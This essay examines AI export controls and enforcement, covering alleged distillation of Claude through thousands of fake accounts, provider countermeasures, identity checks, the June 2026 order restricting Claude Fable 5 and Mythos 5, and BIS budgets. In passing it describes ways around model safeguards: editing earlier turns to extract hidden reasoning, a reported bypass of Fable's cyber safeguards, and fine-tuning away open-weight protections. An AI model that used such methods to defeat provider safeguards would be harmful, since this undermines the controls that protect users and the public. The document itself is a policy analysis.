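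Anthropic says that Moonshot, besides collecting training data, forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot allegedly sent the requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One of the customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analyzing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to judge whether one person was behaving abnormally.

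If this is true, Claude did surveillance work for a military user who thought they were using Kimi. The network addresses pointed to permitted countries and the accounts had no visible Chinese owner, so only the content of the requests exposed the user.

Intermediaries allegedly hid ownership in two more cases. MiniMax allegedly ran a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect conversations for training. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Checks on account holders can't stop this, because a company can buy records without having an account.

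The US government made similar accusations on September 8. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named five companies that Anthropic had also accused, and a sixth, StepFun. It said that the six had targeted OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "core" of their development strategy.

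That last claim is stronger than the public evidence. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But two models on the list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, and the original R1 came out that January. DeepSeek updated both of its models later, which may explain part of the mismatch. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The count of 190 million exchanges doesn't measure that contribution, because some were used to grade or clean data, and a developer may discard much of what it collects.

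### How China and the skeptics answered

The Chinese government gave the fullest reply. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over the accusations. It had earlier made a similar statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. In a note to its translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, CSET observes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that everybody distills.

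The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many models and invite others to build on them, whereas Anthropic forbids its customers to train competing models. The ministry's argument also doesn't cover the fake accounts, or the allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' data to an American company without telling the customers.

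Western skeptics had other complaints. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that many commentators considered Anthropic hypocritical because it had paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a suit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. Lichtenberg also noted that Anthropic had not announced lawsuits against the three developers. TechInformed remarked that the February disclosure coincided with a debate about chip exports, not with any new means of enforcement.

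The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns happened. The timing matters more, because Anthropic used the disclosure to argue for stricter chip controls. It said that Chinese progress depended on American models, so it didn't prove that the controls had failed, and that distilling at scale takes advanced chips anyway. That position gives Anthropic a motive to make the campaigns look important. But it also published the numbers on how easily thousands of fake accounts got past its defenses, which it had a motive to keep quiet about.

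### Inferring purpose from requests

Even a provider that watches every request has to infer the customer's purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users. The apps advertised their service as fully human. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companionship app, so no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

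Biology is harder still. Anthropic has classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. They worked as intended in two of its cases, in which researchers turned to weaker models. In others, scientists in state programs used Claude to study toxins, apparently for medicines, and the classifiers mostly let them continue because the same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules. It concluded that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

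Regional rules served there as a fallback when purpose was unclear, which hindered some harmless research. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Distillation is easier to recognize than a dangerous experiment because it requires many queries. The September advisory suggests that providers look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. It also suggests giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers to make the data less useful. That could be effective, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and so could not appeal.

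Anthropic also now gives every customer a summary of the intermediate steps that Claude, like other advanced models, writes out before answering. The full steps are especially useful for training another model. The company also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal the full steps. On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were collecting around 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the underlying measure, a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of "reasoning tokens" (the fragments of words in those steps) that distillers extracted.

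This is the best result any provider has reported, and much of it probably comes from measures that don't depend on knowing where a customer is or who owns it. But the metric leaves out ordinary answers and finished code, which are useful for training too. Anthropic can't count extraction it fails to detect, so if distillers learned to hide a campaign, the measures would appear to have worked. Distillers can also switch to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker.

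Anthropic says its new defenses against distillation have a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*. The number of innocent customers affected depends on how many people the system screens. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

### Identity checks and privacy

When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban the account if the user doesn't provide it. An individual may have to show a passport or another physical government ID and take a live selfie, which a contractor, Persona, compares with the ID. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the process creates a template of the user's face, which counts as biometric data.

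When the checks began, TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. People can't replace their face the way they can replace a stolen password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. People also ask AI models about illnesses, legal trouble and politics, and may be less frank if a passport is linked to the conversation. Monitoring raises the same concern even when no ID is required. Anthropic's September account of misuse describes one customer's camera footage and another's unfinished grant application, which Anthropic knew about only because it had examined what they sent.

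Anthropic replies that it collects as little data as it needs, uses it only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. The alternatives can also be worse for privacy. A reseller in Beijing may sell its customers' conversations, and some campaigns that monitoring uncovered had exposed the names and company data of hundreds of people.

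That answers the objection better for suspicious accounts than for other customers. If resellers respond by buying verified accounts from real people, a provider will be tempted to check more customers and keep more of their conversations. Anthropic's promises also have an exception for valid legal demands, so a government could obtain records that would not exist without the checks. An ID usually also shows nationality. None of the companies' country lists depends on nationality, and a Chinese citizen in Toronto may use Claude, but a provider that has collected passports can apply a nationality rule if a government imposes one.

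## Government controls on models: weights, and the nationality order of June 2026

The US government has twice tried to apply export controls to AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models, but BIS never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

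### The control on closed weights

Besides limiting chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the list of items that need an export license. The control applied if a developer had used at least 10^26 operations to train a model and kept the weights private. An H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations a second, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach the threshold. Few companies could do that in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, was trained with five times the threshold amount.

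As with chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a license to export the weights to any country, but made an exception for companies in the eighteen allied countries, depending on where the company and its ultimate parent were headquartered. An American developer could therefore have put a model on its own servers in Frankfurt, but would have needed a license to give the weights to a Frankfurt company with a parent in Dubai. The bureau did not want a flat ban because it recognized that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

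The threshold is set in training operations, which are only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 competed with leading American models after about 3 × 10^24 operations of training, 3 percent of the threshold.

The text of the rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, so the weights control still existed, though unenforced, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on other grounds that June. It would have been little use for that purpose anyway, because customers who use a model through an app or an API never receive the weights.

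### Published weights

The Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS described this as its general practice, and restricting such models would have been difficult. Moonshot AI of Beijing has published the weights of its Kimi models. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1.

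Restrictions based on geography, ownership or end use don't work once a model's weights are public. A website can block downloads from Chinese network addresses, but someone in Canada can download the file and post it elsewhere, and those copies remain even if the developer deletes the original. Nobody asks the people who download them who owns their company. A developer can forbid military use in its license, but it cannot monitor requests because the model runs on users' own machines. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta, whose terms prohibited military use, said the use was unauthorized but could do little else.

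*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can also get around a published model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on examples they choose. The provider of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every user at once, but the developer of a published model can only offer a new version, which a malicious user will ignore.

Chip controls still have some effect, since a model needs hardware to run on. But a model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at eight bits per weight, so it can run on a single server with eight H200s, which has 1.13 terabytes of GPU memory and costs perhaps a quarter of a million dollars. Chip controls can limit how many people a Chinese company serves with such a model, but they are unlikely to stop a military laboratory from using it.

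*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is before publication, when the developer has the only copy. An article in Just Security warns that controls on open models would force developers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the people who download them, which would end open access. Chinese and French models would also remain available under an American control.

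Some Trump administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and the industry campaigned against this. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a mistake but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems more workable than a ban, provided that developers reduce the risks before they publish their models.

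### The letter of June 12

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes it as a limited version of Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offered to only a few organizations because it feared hackers might misuse it.

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

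In the EAR, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, and any organization not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore restricted a French programmer on a work visa in San Francisco, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company was not itself restricted, because the definition depends on where a company is incorporated, not on who owns it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that barring foreign employees from a model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

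The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

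Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only spoken evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also said that outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before release without finding a method that defeated them broadly.

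Neither side published the demonstration, so outsiders can't tell how serious it was. Both accounts could be partly true, because finding and fixing flaws is routine work for a company's security team, but a list of those flaws is also useful to an attacker.

### A rule that the supplier could not apply

Anthropic turned off both models for all customers within hours. It had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign persons. Network addresses and payment methods don't show citizenship, and Anthropic was checking identity documents in only a few cases at the time.

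Guessing which users were foreign persons would have been risky. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million users, half of them foreign persons, and sorts them with 99 percent accuracy. It would still let in 500,000 foreign persons, each a possible violation. Wrongly refusing an American breaks no export rule, so a provider will refuse everyone unless it can check the fact the rule depends on.

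Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that it could not block only foreign persons on short notice. Given several months, Anthropic could have asked users for documents and readmitted Americans. But a passport alone would not have been enough, since the United States has roughly 13 million permanent residents who are citizens of other countries. Business accounts are also difficult because the provider may know the company but not the employee typing the request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

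On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter exempted named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The full restriction still applied to Fable. On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement for both models.

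| Date in 2026 | Who needed no license | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | US persons inside the United States | No customers |
| June 26 | Also, for Mythos 5, listed organizations with their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees | Listed organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them to Mythos |
| July 1 | Everyone | The public again for Fable |

A list of named partners solved the practical problem because Anthropic only had to know which organization held an account. The partners' foreign employees were exempt, so nobody had to check passports. The exemption also amounted to an admission that nationality was a poor guide to risk, since a French programmer at a listed company who was treated as a danger on June 25 was acceptable by June 27.

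But a list leaves out every harmless user whom officials have not considered. A small hospital has as much reason as an electricity company to look for flaws in its software, but the Commerce Department is less likely to notice it. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time, so a company on it could not count on keeping access to the model.

### The government's reasons

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. That was a reasonable thing to worry about. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from the public, and a way around Fable's restrictions could have given many people something closer to Mythos.

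An is-informed letter also takes effect as soon as the company receives it, whereas BIS needs months to write a regulation and collect comments. Hackers can copy a working method within hours, so if officials believed Sacks's account, they had reason to act first and settle the details afterward.

One argument for the order's worldwide scope is that a bar on users in China and Russia would have missed those who connected through resellers in Singapore or Japan, as customers of Chinese companies allegedly did that summer. But a reseller can just as easily be American, and the order did not forbid an American criminal from using the bypass against an American hospital. If the safeguards had failed, temporarily withdrawing the model from everyone would have addressed the danger better than a rule about nationality. The order led to such a withdrawal only because Anthropic could not carry it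 out as written.

Critics suspected another motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The suspicion is understandable, but two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

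Anthropic objected to the lack of a statutory process and of published facts, but did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Four House members, two from each party, raised similar points in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether open-weight models still in public use had the same ability. If any did, a foreign intelligence service could have downloaded one while American companies waited to regain access to Fable.

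### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the EAR's end-use restriction on military intelligence and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The first provision fits the order badly because it applies only to certain countries, yet Lutnick used it to restrict a Canadian lawyer drafting a brief. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department's earlier is-informed letters usually concerned sales to specific customers, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The order turned an end-use restriction into a nationality restriction, with no finding about what most of the people it covered were doing.

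The department also had to show that a user who sends a question and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the difficulties. For people abroad, it would mean treating their access as a shipment. For foreigners inside the United States, it depended on the deemed export rule, which treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague, that is an export to Canada, and whether it needs a license normally depends on the rules for Canada. The June order did not distinguish between Canadians and Russians.

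According to the essay, chatting with Fable is probably not a release, because the user sees the answer but never the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

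The order also departed from BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The pending Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

One possible answer for the department was that access may give away part of the technology after all, because of distillation. The Harvard essay replies that people can also work out source code from object code, with much effort, yet the EAR do not treat object code as a deemed export. The comparison is a fair reading of the rules, but it may understate how much distillers can get.

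A second answer is that the model's output might be controlled technology. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for making a controlled hacking tool might qualify even if a model wrote them. Rozenshtein considered this arguable. It would support restricting certain outputs better than restricting the whole model, and Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of output.

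Anthropic might have argued that Fable was already public, since the EAR do not cover published software. That argument seems weak, because customers could use Fable but could not obtain a copy. Oddly, Anthropic would have had a stronger defense against the order if it had posted Fable's weights online for anyone to download, even though nobody could then have withdrawn the model.

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software startup with employees in Canada, used Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order canceled, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the startup's lawyers. No court decided whether using a model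 is an export, so the department can make the same claim again.

### From a letter to a framework

The department withdrew the order on conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. It is still unclear how Anthropic addressed the reported bypass.

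OpenAI went through a similar process without an order. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that the government vetted the group, and quotes OpenAI as not wanting such a process to become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, after about twelve days of restricted release.

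All this happened under an executive order that President Trump had signed on June 2. It set up a voluntary program in which developers let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the program had become compulsory approval in practice. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank well to the left of the foundation, reached much the same conclusion. His *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) repeated the description in Lawfare that October.

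The description is fair but incomplete. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just watched Anthropic lose two products overnight. The arrangement burdens developers as a license would, but without the published criteria, deadline and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

The administration said it had completed the framework on August 1 but did not publish it. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government offices to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Joe Allen, 2026) says the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code. If so, it has the same gap as the Diffusion Rule, because a developer who publishes everything may face no review.

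Officials who choose trusted partners in secret can also favor their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting a powerful model before an election while the other does not. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it while the lists and criteria are secret. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Allied governments have reason to want an answer, because their cyber defenders lost access in June along with everyone else.

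Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional route, in which BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and put models with those features into its temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a license. BIS would still have to decide who could use them, and a nationality-based rule would still require providers to find out each user's citizenship or immigration status.

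## What enforcement costs and who pays

Checking every user's citizenship would cost AI companies far more than requiring the checks would cost the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under AI restrictions, taxpayers fund the agency, suppliers pay for checks and lose lawful sales, and harmless customers go without when a supplier wrongly refuses them. Government budgets show what the agency spends, and company accounts show some of the spending on checks and some of the lost sales, but hardly anyone counts the customers who are wrongly refused.

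### The agency's budget and staff

*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that BIS had $235 million to spend in fiscal year 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027. A draft bill summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give it $414.2 million. The money also has to cover controls on machine tools and firearms, tariff investigations, and a ban on Chinese and Russian software in cars.

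The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China in six months would cost about $26 billion at $30,000 each, roughly 110 times the bureau's annual budget. Nvidia billed customers outside the United States for about $69 billion in the year to January 2025, according to its annual report. That total is only a rough guide to the scale, because it includes chips for video games and the chips did not always go to the billing address. The buyer in the Supermicro case alone spent more than ten times BIS's annual budget on servers.

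| | Latest figure | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
| All positions | 585 (in 2024) | 1,077 |

The enforcement figures come from Kessler's July 2026 House testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*. The total number of positions requested comes from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler said that the enforcement unit was "spread too thin" and ought to be "orders of magnitude larger", though his request would little more than double it. He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But nobody can say how large the unit should be, because GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016.

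The number of officers abroad limits how many shipments BIS can follow. In June 2025 there were 12, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Officers abroad carried out about 88 percent of that fiscal year's 1,840 end-use checks, which is about 135 for each of 12 officers, or one every other working day.

Most of the new money would go to enforcement. The licensing office had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while enforcement grew from 171 to 247. Since then the licensing office has lost almost a fifth of its staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. The 2027 request would add 38 engineers and technical experts, but mainly to support enforcement cases. Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*, a law firm's commentary, found nothing in the request about the license backlog.

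### How long a license takes

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 62 days on average to process a license application, up from 38 in fiscal 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, blamed the current leadership in a July letter and noted that BIS had processed 20 percent fewer applications than its average for 2019 to 2023. BIS replies that processing already took 60 days on average in 2024 and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work in 2025. On those figures, most of the slowdown happened before President Trump returned to office.

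Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed compliance managers at 31 technology companies in early 2026, and 56 percent of those who answered the question reported an average wait of more than 180 days. Three industry associations distributed the survey but did not fund it. CSIS warns that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Two thirds of the companies were semiconductor companies, whose applications are harder than most.

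Part of the difference may be because the 62-day average covers only applications that BIS has processed. If BIS decides 90 applications in 30 days each and leaves ten undecided for a year, its average is still 30 days. Several companies told CSIS that their applications for China were stuck at the last stage, waiting for instructions from the bureau's leaders.

Buyers in friendly countries also wait for licenses. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites chip industry data showing that licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in early 2025. BIS has usually approved applications. In fiscal 2023 it approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000, and Marine Link reported that it denied only 2 percent. The main burden of applying was therefore the wait, which falls on harmless buyers as much as on dangerous ones.

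### Whether fines pay for enforcement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the House in April that fines would cover the cost of new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The past year seems to support this. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that the enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties, along with more than $81 million in forfeited property.

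A few large cases account for most of the civil penalties BIS imposes. In fiscal 2025 the total was $108 million, of which Cadence, a maker of chip design software, owed $95 million. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026 the total was a little over $258 million, of which Applied Materials owed $252 million. In a year without such a case, the unit might not cover its costs.

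Fines also come from companies with money and a reputation to protect in the United States. A warehouse in Malaysia that repacks smuggled servers is unlikely to pay one. If Congress judged BIS by its revenue, the bureau would have a reason to pursue mistakes by large exporters ahead of deliberate smuggling by small ones. Revenue would also fall if the fines succeeded in deterring violations.

### What one check involves

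Software can check a delivery address against a country list in under a second, and the supplier repeats the check for every shipment. An AI company can check a customer's network address at every connection for almost nothing. Most suppliers leave the expensive part, tracking the goods after delivery, to the government.

Tracing ownership takes staff time because every company in the chain has to be looked up. Banks run similar checks on business customers. In a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells software for this work, just over half of the banks put the cost of one review at roughly $1,500 to $3,000. The supplier also has to repeat the review periodically or pay a data company to watch for changes in ownership.

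A server with eight H100s costs about $240,000, so a $2,000 review adds less than 1 percent to the price. A chatbot subscriber who pays $20 a month would take more than eight years to cover the cost of the same review. Tracing ownership is therefore practical for chip sales and rentals, and perhaps for an AI company's largest business customers, but not for the general public.

An end-use restriction requires a supplier to monitor a customer for as long as the customer uses the product. The cost depends on how much the customer does and how much of that activity looks unusual, so the supplier can't know it when signing the contract. Nobody has published what this monitoring costs for AI chips.

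### The burden on exporters

BIS has to estimate the paperwork each new rule will create, and for years it has put the time needed to fill in a license application at about half an hour. That may be accurate for the form itself, but 40 percent of the companies that responded to CSIS had hired outside consultants or lawyers to help get licenses. Some had picked law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn where their applications stood. Small companies are less able to afford such help.

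*Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), a CSIS analysis published in November with experts from the University of Georgia, links this burden to the Commerce Department putting more effort into enforcement and less into contact with industry. Companies therefore have to work out more of the rules themselves as the risk of punishment grows. Powers proposes four steps to keep compliance manageable. In September, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) had similarly noted that fines were rising while government training had slowed.

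The bureau's figures complicate this account a little. It answered 35,516 phone calls and emails from exporters in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before. But the increase may reflect more confusion among exporters, and only 8 percent of the companies in the CSIS survey called BIS very responsive. Guidance costs little compared with what it can save. For example, one clear answer from BIS on whether small Chinese tenants count together under the remote access rule would spare every data center operator from paying a lawyer for an uncertain opinion.

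### What banks spend and what they catch

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and researchers have tried to measure both the cost and the results. The most quoted estimate of the cost is $206 billion a year worldwide, including $61 billion in the United States and Canada. It comes from a 2023 survey of about 1,200 compliance managers by the research firm Forrester for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and benefits if the problem looks large. The managers estimated their own costs, and Forrester extrapolated from those estimates to whole countries.

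GAO's 2020 report on bank reporting is smaller in scope but more careful. GAO examined the 2018 costs of 11 American banks and credit unions and found that complying with the anti-money-laundering law accounted for about 2 percent of operating expenses at the smaller ones and less than 1 percent at the larger ones. Checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious activity each made up a little under 30 percent of the compliance cost. The sample is too small to represent the whole industry, but GAO is publicly funded and had no commercial interest in the findings.

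The results are harder to measure, because nobody knows how much criminal money exists. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime combined earlier studies and estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009. It estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of this, probably around 0.2 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that the confiscations member states reported for 2010 to 2014 amounted to 1.1 percent of criminal income. Ronald Pol argued in a 2020 paper that the worldwide share was about 0.1 percent, and that banks and other businesses spent over a hundred times more on compliance than governments recovered.

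These estimates of the share of criminal money seized differ by a factor of ten, but all are low. They understate what the checks achieve, because seizure is only one possible result. Some criminals give up, some pay a launderer a large commission, and some go to prison after a bank's report even though the money is gone. The checks could therefore be a useful deterrent even if little money is seized.

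AI chips should be easier to control than money, because a few companies make nearly all the best ones and each chip has a serial number. Access to a model through an API is more like money, because millions of people use it and their requests look similar. The banks' record is therefore a poor guide to what checks on chip buyers could achieve, but it suggests that AI companies would struggle to screen everybody.

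### Why accurate checks produce false alarms

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are barred. Its check catches 99 percent of the barred customers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. It will flag

0.99 × 100 = 99 barred customers

and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless ones.

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,098 flagged customers are barred. The check is accurate, but harmless customers outnumber barred ones by so much that even a small error rate produces far more mistaken flags than correct ones.

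A second check helps a lot if its mistakes have different causes from the first's. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and the company refuses only customers who fail both. It would catch 98 of the barred customers and refuse about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the refusals would be correct. A company more worried about missing barred customers could instead refuse anyone who fails either check.

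| Who is refused | Barred customers refused | Harmless customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Those who fail a single check | 99 | 9,999 |
| Those who fail both checks | 98 | 100 |
| Those who fail at least one of two | Nearly all 100 | About 19,900 |

The improvement depends on the two checks being independent. A Canadian engineer living in Shanghai for a year may have both a network address and a payment card from there, so checking the card adds little information. If half of the harmless customers who failed the first check were certain to fail the second for the same reason, about 5,050 would fail both, and only about 2 percent of the refusals would be correct.

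The second check can cost more per customer than the first because only flagged customers need it. At $2,000 each, ownership reviews would cost $2 billion for all one million customers but about $20 million for the 10,098 flagged. That is still more than $200,000 for each barred customer found. Spending that much may be worthwhile to stop a weapons program, but hardly to stop a student from using a reseller.

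The same check works much better for companies that sell or rent chips. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 20 of which would use chips for a feared purpose, an equally accurate check would flag about 20 companies correctly and 10 wrongly. Two out of three flags would be right because barred customers are a much larger share of all customers. Few real checks are this accurate, particularly when a customer has tried to look harmless.

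### Refusing whole groups

A supplier that finds careful checks too expensive can refuse everyone who looks risky. Banks call this de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of dozens of money transfer companies, including the largest one serving Somalia, because it feared that criminals or terrorists could use the companies. Somalia had hardly any banks, so Somalis abroad were sending home more than a billion dollars a year through such companies. The decision therefore also threatened the income of families nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

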